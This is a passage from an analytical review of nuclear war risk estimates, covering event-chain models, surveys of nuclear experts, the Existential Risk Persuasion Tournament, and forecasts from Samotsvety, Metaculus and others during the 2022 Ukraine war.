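Lundgren starts with the same opinions as Hellman but gives Kennedy and Bundy equal weight, and gets a 21% chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in deliberate nuclear war. He assumes that the other Cold War crises were together as dangerous as one more missile crisis. Because neither the missile crisis nor the others led to a major military attack, he lowers the estimate to 7.5% for the missile crisis and 7.5% for the others together, or 14% overall.

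*Mishaps.* Lundgren extends a list of 20 American accidents and false alarms to cover the Soviet side and gives the most dangerous kinds more weight. He estimates a 35% chance that one of these mishaps would have started a nuclear war during the Cold War. Without the 1983 false alarm handled by the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, the estimate would be 15%, so more than half of it depends on how to classify Petrov's decision. Petrov doubted the warning, but Lundgren counts the incident as the one case in which the system mistook a mishap for an attack, because Soviet procedure called for treating the warning as real.

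*Conventional war.* Two wars involving most of the great powers began between 1855 and 1945. From this, Lundgren estimates a 2.5% chance of such a war starting in any year that begins in peace. He assumes that nuclear weapons deter an unknown share of these wars and that 65% of the rest would turn nuclear. He puts the chance of nuclear war by this route at 19%.

Lundgren combines these figures in two ways. The first counts only the crises and mishaps that occurred, and puts the risk over the 44 years of the Cold War at 44%, or 1.3% a year. The second, which gives the 61% figure, also allows for worse luck, such as a conventional world war, or a crisis in the later Cold War, when both sides were readier to launch on warning of an attack. That is 1.4% a year over all 66 years, but Lundgren assigns all the risk to the Cold War, which gives 2.1% a year for that period.

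When Lundgren halved or doubled ten of the main assumptions, always in the direction that lowered the risk, the 61% estimate fell to 16%. Moving them all the other way raised it to 95%. Those extremes correspond to about 0.3% and 4.4% a year over the 66 years. The ten assumptions probably don't all err in the same direction, but a factor of two is a modest error for numbers with so little evidence behind them.

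### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that the modellers invented the most important numbers. In the 2021 version of his argument, Hellman suggests about a 25% chance that one Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Lundgren puts the chance of war at 80% if officers had mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, and at 40% if officers had believed the five-missile warning that Petrov received. Neither explains why the true figures couldn't be a tenth as large.

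Hellman replies that everyone who calls the risk high or low is guessing, and that with a model they at least have to show where they disagree. He adds that an error matters only if correcting it would change the decision. The design standard for a modern nuclear power plant allows at most a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year. The bottom of Hellman's 2008 range is 200 times that limit, so even if that figure were a hundred times too high, the true risk would still exceed the standard. This is a good argument for giving the danger more attention, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the actual rate.

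Hellman no longer uses the chain for a first estimate. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, a submission to the US National Academies, argues that it is enough to estimate the annual risk to the nearest power of ten. At 10% a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without nuclear war would be less than one in 500, so 10% is almost certainly too high. 0.1% seems too low to him because it implies that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1%, meaning roughly 0.3% to 3%.

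The upper limit is sound, but the lower one is mostly intuition, since the absence of nuclear war so far fits a risk of 0.1% a year at least as well as 1%. Hellman says that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled agree with both limits, but their agreement is not evidence about the risk. He makes a stronger case that rough estimates are useful, because even one that is wrong by a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a tolerable risk from an intolerable one. A risk of one in 100 million a year, comparable to that of an extinction-level asteroid, would be tolerable, whereas 1% a year would give a child born today a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war by the age of 85.

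Each model also leaves out some routes to war. Hellman's covers only Cuba, and Barrett and colleagues' covers only false alarms between two countries. Lundgren omits unauthorized launches, surprise attacks in peacetime and irrational leaders. The modellers reply that these gaps make their estimates too low, but guesses that are too high for the included routes could offset this.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid even if the steps are dependent, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and Hellman says that his are. Dependence is a more serious problem for Barrett and colleagues, who assume that false alarms occur at a constant rate whether or not there is a crisis. Crises can cause accidents. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace,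 and American destroyers forced a submarine with a nuclear torpedo to the surface. Barrett and colleagues also assume that the two governments' actions don't affect when crises occur, so their model contains no bargaining.

Finally, Hellman uses a constant annual rate for the future, even though he thinks the worst month of the missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955 in only 0.13% of the time. He does this because nobody can predict when the next such month will come. A constant rate is reasonable for estimating risk over the next 50 years, but not for a week in which a crisis is already under way.

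Figures from 1962 could now be too high or too low. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues suspected that Hellman's crisis rate was too high, because most of the evidence for it dated from the Cold War. But the chance that a crisis ends in war may have risen. Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret for six days while he and his advisers argued. One of them, George Ball, later said that if they had chosen within the first 48 hours, they would almost certainly have chosen wrongly and forced the Soviet Union to respond in kind. Hellman doubts that today's media would give a president so much time.

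### The National Academies review

Hellman had submitted his comments to a study ordered by Congress, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The study gives no estimate of its own because estimating the risk was not part of the committee's task. The committee concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that the many routes to it depend on one another and on what the people involved believe and intend. Because these uncertainties are so large, it called the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear".

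The committee was more positive about using event chains for narrower questions, such as whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended. It described Hellman's order-of-magnitude approach as intuitive and worth investigating, but noted that the approach has the usual problems of expert opinion and that few people have tested it. In its second-phase report, the National Academies said the benefit of a good risk analysis comes largely from listing outcomes, the paths to them, and the assumptions and dependencies involved.

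The committee also concluded that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. For example, Barrett and colleagues modeled the effect of keeping American and Russian missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check an alarm. If both countries did this, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If leaders would never launch in calm periods, it would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%. The size of the benefit depends on the assumption, but decision makers can see that moving the submarines helps in both cases without knowing the true annual risk.

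### How often crises arise and how often they end in war

Someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year might expect a crisis every ten years with a 10% chance of war, or one every 50 years with a 50% chance. A survey that collects only the annual figure cannot distinguish these beliefs. A chain of events separates how often crises occur from how likely each is to lead to war, so the three models can be compared on both.

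| Model | Crises per year | Chance that a crisis ends in war | What counts as war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | 0.02 | 1–25% | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Barrett and colleagues | 0.027 on average | About 40% | A launch after a false alarm |
| Lundgren, conditions of 1962 | 0.045 | 14% | Nuclear war by attack or mishap |
| Lundgren, launch on warning | 0.045 | 37% | Nuclear war by attack or mishap |

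The 40% figure comes from dividing Barrett and colleagues' mean annual risk during crises, about 1%, by their average crisis rate, and does not appear in their paper. It is probably too high because it relies on their doubtful estimate of how readily leaders would launch.

The crisis rates differ by little more than a factor of two, but this is mainly because all three models draw on the Cuban missile crisis. The per-crisis probabilities range from 1% to about 40%, and almost nothing in the historical record can narrow that range. Lundgren's two rows also show that the per-crisis probability depends on the conditions of the crisis, since the same confrontation becomes more than twice as dangerous when leaders have only minutes to respond to a warning. Anyone applying these models to AI systems would have to ask which conditions the per-crisis figure assumes.

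Even the per-crisis figure includes more than bargaining failure. In Lundgren's estimate for 1962, about half of the 14% comes from deliberate military action and half from mishaps. The mishaps are still partly connected to the bargaining, because a government that practises brinkmanship deliberately raises the risk of an accident to make its opponent back down.

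## Surveys of nuclear experts

Hellman, Lundgren and the other modellers had to guess at steps for which historical data were lacking. A survey gathers such guesses from many specialists, so the result depends less on one person's judgement and shows how much the specialists disagree. Booker points out in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that for events as rare as a failure of nuclear deterrence, expert knowledge may be the only source of information for long periods.

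### The 2024 study

Williams and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys, for the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. They interviewed a few senior specialists to find questions on which experts were likely to disagree, then emailed 514 experts and advertised through professional organizations. They also asked each candidate to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would not.

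Of the 239 experts who registered, 171 met the experience requirement of five years in nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. In spring 2024, 110 of them completed a survey on how a catastrophe might happen, and that summer 109 of those 110 completed a second survey on policies to prevent it. Forty-one superforecasters also completed the first survey, and 39 of them completed the second. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys combined. In addition, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

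The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as an annual rate | Middle half as annual rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.25% | 0.05–1% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% | 0.007–0.11% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% | 0.05–2% |

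Participants who gave high forecasts pointed to conflicts and tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decay of arms control. Those who gave low forecasts stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that most leaders are rational enough to fear retaliation. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely.

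In October 2025, Harvard's Belfer Center published a seminar abstract, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, for an article based on the study. The abstract gives the same medians for experts and superforecasters.

### How a catastrophe might start

Williams and colleagues asked participants for the chance of various events before 2030, and then how each event would change their forecasts for 2045. Leaving tests aside, they divided nuclear explosions into deliberate attacks, inadvertent attacks launched in the mistaken belief that an attack is under way, and accidental explosions that no leader ordered.

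| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk of catastrophe multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate detonation | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental detonation | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Russia and the US fight | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Russia and another NATO member fight | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
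| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| India and Pakistan fight | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

All figures are medians, and "fight" means a conflict that kills more than 500 people in a calendar year. The median participant thought an accidental explosion would not change the risk. Roughly 15% would lower their forecast after one, and some of them explained that it might push governments to reduce the danger.

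Multiplying the experts' 5% by four gives about a 20% chance of catastrophe if a state deliberately uses a nuclear weapon before 2030. The superforecasters' equivalent is about 7%. Hellman assumed a 10–50% chance that nuclear use would lead to full-scale war, so the experts roughly agree with him and the superforecasters are more optimistic.

The rows on fighting come closest to the per-crisis figures in the event-chain models. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 at about 16% if Russia and the United States fought, and the superforecasters put it at 3%. These figures overstate the chance that the fighting itself would cause a catastrophe, because they include catastrophes that would have happened anyway. They also reflect what participants would infer from the event. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, would be dangerous in itself, but it would also be a sign that relations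 were worse than participants had thought.

The experts' answers are hard to reconcile with a constant annual risk. At 0.25% a year, the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 would be about 1.4%. The median chances of a deliberate and an inadvertent detonation by then add up to only 2.3%, so about 60% of those detonations would have to lead to 10 million deaths. That is three times the share suggested by the experts' multiplier.

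Medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other, and experts may expect the danger to grow after 2030, so the 0.25% is only an average over two decades. Some answers were also inconsistent, and Williams and colleagues had to drop at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants.

Participants also divided the probability of causing a catastrophe among the main rivalries. They assigned the largest share to Russia and NATO, and fairly similar shares to China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. A model based only on the United States and Russia would therefore leave out most of the risk they identified.

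### A crisis communications network

Both groups expected a secure crisis communication network to reduce the risk of catastrophe more than any of the other five general policies in the second survey. The network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk during a crisis, in pairs or together. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. For this question, participants had to consider only the effects of the policy itself, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between states.

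Many supporters cited the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that leaders need to communicate well. Sceptics replied that some states have left existing hotlines unused, that a government could use the network to mislead its opponents, and that better communication would not remove the reasons for conflict. Experts put the chance of governments setting up such a network at 15%, and superforecasters at 10%.

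The median expert estimated that three-quarters of the risk would remain even with a reliable way to talk. The other measures would each do less. Experts estimated that the risk would fall by 20% if each nuclear state reviewed how its own systems might cause an accidental or mistaken launch, and by half if all six policies were adopted together. An American promise never to use nuclear weapons first would not change the median participant's forecast.

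### Earlier surveys

In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the 2024 study, asked 34 people, including 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average answers were 5% for the next 10 years, 11% for 25, 29% for 50 and 40% for 100, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues.

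The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, and people who thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10% had to answer zero. Respondents could not answer 1% or 5%, which is a serious defect in a question about nuclear war.

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) reported much higher estimates. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. The mean ten-year estimate was 29.2%, raised by some very high answers, including four of 100%.

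A decade later, the think tank Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21) polled 50 national security experts. PS21 (2015) put the chance of a nuclear conflict killing more people than the Second World War at 6.8% "on average" over 20 years. That figure appears to be halfway between a median of 5% and a mean of about 8.5%, which would explain why Williams and colleagues give 5% in their text and 6.8% in their table. They also give the horizon as 25 years in one place and 2030 in the other, so the annual rate below uses the poll's original 20 years.

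| Survey | Event | Horizon | Typical answer | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 experts | Any use of nuclear weapons in combat | 50 years | 29% (mean) | 0.68% |
| 2005, 79 experts | Any attack with a nuclear explosion, including terrorism | 10 years | 20% (median) | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 experts | Nuclear war killing more than about 80 million | 20 years | 5% (median) | 0.26% |
| 2024, 110 experts | Nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million | About 21 years | 5% (median) | 0.25% |
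| 2024, 41 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million | About 21 years | 1% (median) | 0.05% |

The time horizon in the question can also affect the implied annual rate. The 23 non-specialists in the 1997 survey gave average probabilities of 13% over ten years and 42% over a hundred, which correspond to 1.4% and 0.5% a year. They may have expected the world to become safer, or they may have underestimated how quickly a small risk accumulates, as people tend to do. The specialists' answers varied less, implying 0.5% to 0.7% a year for all four horizons.

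### Different events and different opinions

The experts' annual rates differ by a factor of about nine, mostly because of the 2005 survey. In that survey, 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. If terrorists also accounted for 79% of the risk, the rate of attacks by states would be about 0.4% a year, not far from the 1997 figure. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 79% is a share of respondents, not of probability, but terrorism could plausibly explain most of the gap between the two surveys.

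The death threshold seems to have affected respondents' estimates less than it should have. The event in the 2015 survey had to kill about eight times as many people as the one in the 2024 survey, yet the two medians imply almost the same annual rate. The 2015 respondents may have been more worried. Or 5% may be what many people say when they think a terrible event is unlikely but want others to take it seriously.

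Disagreement among individuals is larger than any of these differences. Everyone in the 2024 study forecast the same event by the same date, but the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.05% to 1% a year, a factor of 20.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) found a similar pattern when it reanalysed Lugar's survey, which also covered biological, chemical and radiological attacks. The type of weapon and the time horizon (five or ten years) explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The paper could not identify what explained the rest because Lugar had not published respondents' reasoning.

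Some of the variation may not reflect real beliefs about risk. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 people gave answers in the fifties, while only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts chose exactly 50%. Some of them may have meant "I don't know", but their answers count as very high forecasts.

PS21's *Is the risk of nuclear war rising?* (2015) also split one risk into steps, as the event chains do. Respondents gave India and Pakistan a 40% chance of direct conflict over 20 years and a 9% chance of a nuclear exchange. These estimates imply that about one such conflict in four or five would turn nuclear. That may be too high, since the two countries had already fought several border wars without using nuclear weapons.

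### Scoring old forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 yet, but Tetlock and colleagues scored related ones. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. All the forecast periods had ended by 2022.

They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not.

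| Topic | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters. They also beat a simple rule that assigned every country the event's actual frequency, which no forecaster could have known in advance. They still led when the researchers rescored the forecasts as though Iran had acquired the bomb. Specialists in border disputes had no lead, and errors on that topic grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation as the forecast horizon lengthened.

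The results are encouraging about expert judgement on nuclear proliferation, but that is a narrow area. Only 15 proliferation specialists took part in the two rounds, and Tetlock had chosen slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. A weapons programme takes years and leaves visible signs, such as reactors, whereas a nuclear war might begin within days of a crisis that nobody foresaw. That makes nuclear war more like a border conflict, and possibly even harder to predict.

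The specialists also scored better on nuclear war itself, at 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year horizons, but only because they gave lower probabilities to something that did not happen. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than the non-specialists, at 0.85 against 0.73.

The 2024 forecasts will have the same problem. If no catastrophe happens by 2045, a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% will score 0.0025. Both are excellent scores, and that outcome would be only 4% more likely under the lower forecast than under the higher. Waiting will therefore barely help settle the disagreement between experts and superforecasters unless the catastrophe happens.

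### Whether experts overstate the risk

People who think nuclear war is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it. They may also benefit if the danger seems large. In a companion review of writing about Lugar's survey, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk because it makes their expertise more valuable and can bring them prominence and funding. Bialik added that politicians who commission such surveys usually want to raise awareness, and alarming results help them do it.

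Lugar put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at as much as 70% over ten years. Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks in the survey had happened nearly two decades later, and they judge the experts' predictions to have been poor.

That verdict is too harsh for nuclear attack alone, because a 20% forecast leaves an 80% chance of no attack. Arms Control Wonk (2009) made a similar mistake when it suggested that Lugar's five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 was a terrible year. The absence of all four kinds of attack is better evidence of exaggeration, though even a correct 70% forecast leaves a 30% chance of no attack.

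A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. A 2018 NDU Press article, with charts by Graham Allison, one of Lugar's respondents, illustrates how much prevention could matter. If governments cut the annual chance of nuclear terrorism from 10% to 1%, the chance of 50 years without an attack would rise from 0.5% to about 60%. Prevention is a fair defence in principle, but it could excuse almost any failed warning without evidence that prevention reduced the risk by that much.

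Other evidence suggests that experts do not simply exaggerate nuclear risks. In 1997, specialists gave nuclear war a lower chance over the next 10 and 25 years than non-specialists did. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than everyone else. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. In 2024, the public's median estimate of nuclear risk was twice the experts'.

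The 2024 data also allow a more direct test, because experts chose which rivalry to answer questions about according to their expertise. Those who chose the Korean peninsula gave it a median 28% chance of being the main cause of any catastrophe, while the other experts gave it 20%. Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between those who chose a rivalry and those who didn't for the other three rivalries. Forecasts also did not rise or fall significantly with years of experience. People at advocacy organizations tended to give higher forecasts and people in government lower ones, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

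Opinions about deterrence are another possible source of bias. In 1997, people who considered deterrence fragile gave much higher chances of nuclear war, and the correlation was strong at every time horizon. In 2024, experts with that view again gave higher forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant, and superforecasters with that view gave lower forecasts than other superforecasters.

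These comparisons cannot correct for the experts who did not respond. At most about a fifth of the people emailed took part, and experts who dislike making numerical estimates about nuclear war were probably less willing to spend hours doing so. Most respondents worked in universities and think tanks. The survey was available only in English and drew very few people from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East, so its answers about Russia, China and the Koreas come mostly from people outside those countries.

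The superforecasters' 1% may be biased too. Superforecasters have less professional stake in the subject than the experts and spent longer on the surveys, a median of about 13 hours against 7.5. But they are also an unusual group, 93% male and about half born in the United States. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence that some forecasters consistently beat chance comes from questions that resolved within one to six months.

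## Forecasting tournaments and forecasts made during crises

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same precisely worded questions, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. Under a good scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. With the Brier score, someone who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q* worsens their expected score by (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. Reporting 50% while believing 60% worsens it by 0.01, but reporting 0.1% while believing 1% worsens it by only about 0.00008, even though this understates the risk tenfold.

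The outcomes are almost as little help. An organizer would need about 330 independent questions on which nothing happened to favour a forecaster who says 0.1% over one who says 1% by odds of 20 to 1, and there aren't that many independent questions to ask about nuclear war. Betting doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who correctly bets on nuclear war may be unable to collect. The blogger thezvi, in *Ukraine Post #8*, called scoring rules and wagers essentially useless here, though one can still look back and judge whether the reasoning was good.

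A tournament can still make people answer the same question and confront each other's arguments, which an ordinary survey doesn't.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October and included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, compared them and tried to change each other's minds. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these final medians for nuclear weapons:

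| Group | A tenth of humanity killed by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Public | 4% | 6% | 10% | 2% |

Only 13 nuclear experts answered these questions. Their answers imply an annual probability of about 0.11% or 0.12% at every date, and the superforecasters' answers imply between 0.05% and 0.07%. The public was less consistent, with an implied annual probability that falls from about 0.45% in its forecasts for 2030 to 0.14% in those for 2100.

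The two expert groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for the death of a tenth of humanity but by a factor of more than seven for extinction. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Some also thought the years to 2024 were unusually dangerous, while others thought this view was an overreaction to the news from Ukraine.

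Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. This is not very surprising for nuclear war, since the participants could all see the same history and probably differed mainly in their starting assumptions.

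### The 2025 follow-up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both easily beat the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended current trends. The institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

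Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Participants' short-term accuracy was also unrelated to how worried they were about long-term catastrophe, so the results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.5% for nuclear weapons to the experts' 1%.

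The follow-up shows that scepticism about dramatic change, which is right on most questions, failed on AI, the subject where change was fastest. The experts did better but still gave what happened less than a one in four chance. These errors were about how quickly AI would improve, not how AI systems would behave, so they don't show that either group's forecasts of AI catastrophe were too low.

### Spring 2022

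Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, while the tournament was still being planned, and within weeks other groups were forecasting the risk of nuclear war. The prediction platform Metaculus recruited 13 forecasters with strong records, looking mainly among the top 2% of its users. According to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), their median forecast for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia before the end of that year, with each side launching at least 100 warheads, was 0.35%. The forecast dates from 24 March, so it covers about nine months. At the same rate, the risk over a full year would be about 0.45%.

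The Metaculus forecasters considered a mistake or false alarm more likely to start such a war than escalation from a clash between NATO and Russia. They counted two serious false alarms in 50 years, the one Petrov handled in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995, a rate of 4% a year, or about 3% over nine months. Even if the whole 0.35% came from false alarms, only about one alarm in nine would lead to war, compared with one in three by Barrett and colleagues' method.

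Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had won several competitions, wanted to know whether people should leave London. It split the risk of dying there within a month into four steps and combined eight people's forecasts (Samotsvety, 2022). J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy researcher at the think tank New America, then criticized the result and gave his own estimates.

| Step, each given the one before | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
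|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| Someone still in central London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Samotsvety's estimate was about 24 in a million, and the group advised against evacuating. But the highest of the eight individual forecasts was more than a million times the lowest, so the estimate depended heavily on the averaging method. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low forecasts much more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, forecasts of 10% and 0.001% have an ordinary average of about 5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives only about 0.1%. All eight forecasts together gave about 3 in a million, and leaving out the highest and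 lowest raised this eightfold to the final estimate.

### Scoblic's critique

Scoblic objected to starting with the chance of a nuclear war between NATO and Russia, because such a war is as unprecedented as a nuclear strike on London and no easier to estimate. He preferred to start with a conventional war, which would almost certainly come first and has at least some history to draw on. In 2018, for example, American troops fought Russian mercenaries in Syria and the fighting did not spread. He put the chance of a conventional war that killed at least 100 troops at 5% within a year, and the chance of such a war turning nuclear at 25%. Multiplying the two gives 1.25% a year, compared with Samotsvety's 0.8%.

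Scoblic's final figure is about 15 times Samotsvety's, though their estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ by a factor of only about 1.6. Most of the gap comes from what they expected to happen after a nuclear war began. Samotsvety's 18% implies an 82% chance that London would escape after NATO and Russia had begun using nuclear weapons on each other. Scoblic thought this far too confident, because strategists have argued since the Cold War began about whether anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started. He cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise ended in global nuclear war every time.

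Two of the forecasters, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, replied that their readers would leave London much earlier than Scoblic assumed, which alone explained a factor of about three in the gap between their estimates. They also said his base rate was too high. Luisa Rodríguez had earlier averaged various estimates and put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. The geometric mean of the same estimates is 0.13%. Scoblic accepted this and said it would lower his figure a bit.

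Scoblic and the forecasters disagreed about events without precedent. Scoblic thought nuclear war came close to "Knightian uncertainty", the economist Frank Knight's term for a future that past statistics can't help to quantify. The forecasters answered that Laplace's rule provides a starting point even for an event that hasn't happened yet. Scoblic asked whether anyone had tested such methods on comparable rare events.

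He had also suggested that 50–50 was a reasonable guess about escalation to London, given how little anyone knows. The forecasters replied that complete ignorance does not mean 50–50. If the possible outcomes are an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and a wider war, someone who knows nothing should give each of them 25%. Scoblic pointed out that one could just as well list containment on one battlefield, in one region, in the whole of Ukraine and so on, until a wider war looked very unlikely.

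Scoblic is right about this, but the objection also applies to his own 50–50 estimate, which comes from dividing the possibilities into two. No neutral way of counting outcomes will settle the matter. The estimate has to rest on a judgement about how leaders would behave after the first nuclear strike, and neither side had any direct evidence about that.

### October 2022

By the autumn, Ukraine was retaking territory, and the pressing question was whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon there. In early October, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance at 16% within a year, with its seven forecasters' estimates ranging from 0.5% to 42%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a paper mostly about when advanced AI will arrive, lists this forecast alongside others from that autumn by two forecasting organizations, Good Judgment and the Swift Centre, and two prediction markets, Polymarket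 and Hypermind.

| Source | Forecast of Russian use | Period | If the same risk lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 4 October | 16% | 12 months | 16% |
| Swift Centre | 9% | 6 months | 17% |
| Polymarket | 6% | 2 months | 31% |
| Hypermind | 11% | 2 months | 50% |
| Good Judgment, 18 November | 5% | 12 months | 5% |

The last column shows why a forecast made in a crisis should not be annualized. Samotsvety also gave a 5.3% chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon within one month. At that rate, the risk over twelve months would be 48%, three times the group's forecast for the year. The group put about a third of the year's risk in the first month because its members expected the danger to pass or at least decline.

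Good Judgment made its forecast six weeks after Samotsvety's, when Russia had already withdrawn from the city of Kherson, so the gap between 16% and 5% may be due as much to news as to disagreement. On 19 October Samotsvety added a note that its estimates already seemed a bit out of date. The *Forecasting Newsletter for October 2022*, by a member of the group, said the probability now seemed much lower.

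Samotsvety again estimated the later steps. Given Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, it put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within a month at 2.5%, and the chance of a strike on London within a month of that at 14%. Multiplying the three steps gives 0.019%, but when the forecasters directly estimated the chance of London being hit in October, their combined answer was 0.066%. In Samotsvety's discussion of the gap, Sempere noted that the direct estimate should have been the lower of the two, since it required every step to happen within October, and added that a threefold discrepancy is fairly normal for events below 1%.

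Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. That outcome had an 84% chance if Samotsvety's 16% risk estimate was right and a 95% chance if the true risk was 5%. Someone who had thought the two risk estimates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only 53 to 47. The outcome is strong evidence against any forecast that a nuclear attack was nearly certain.

Forecasters can look skilful on a question about nuclear use without following events. On Metaculus' question *Will Russia detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine before 2024?* (2022), the combined forecast of 1,152 participants scored 97.3 out of a possible 100. Someone who entered 2% on the first day and never changed it would have scored about 97.

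### The 50% intelligence estimate

The highest estimate that autumn came from the US government. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, as reported in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, American intelligence in late September put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. Woodward writes in *Excerpts From 'War'* that the assessment had risen from about 5% to 10% and then to 50%.

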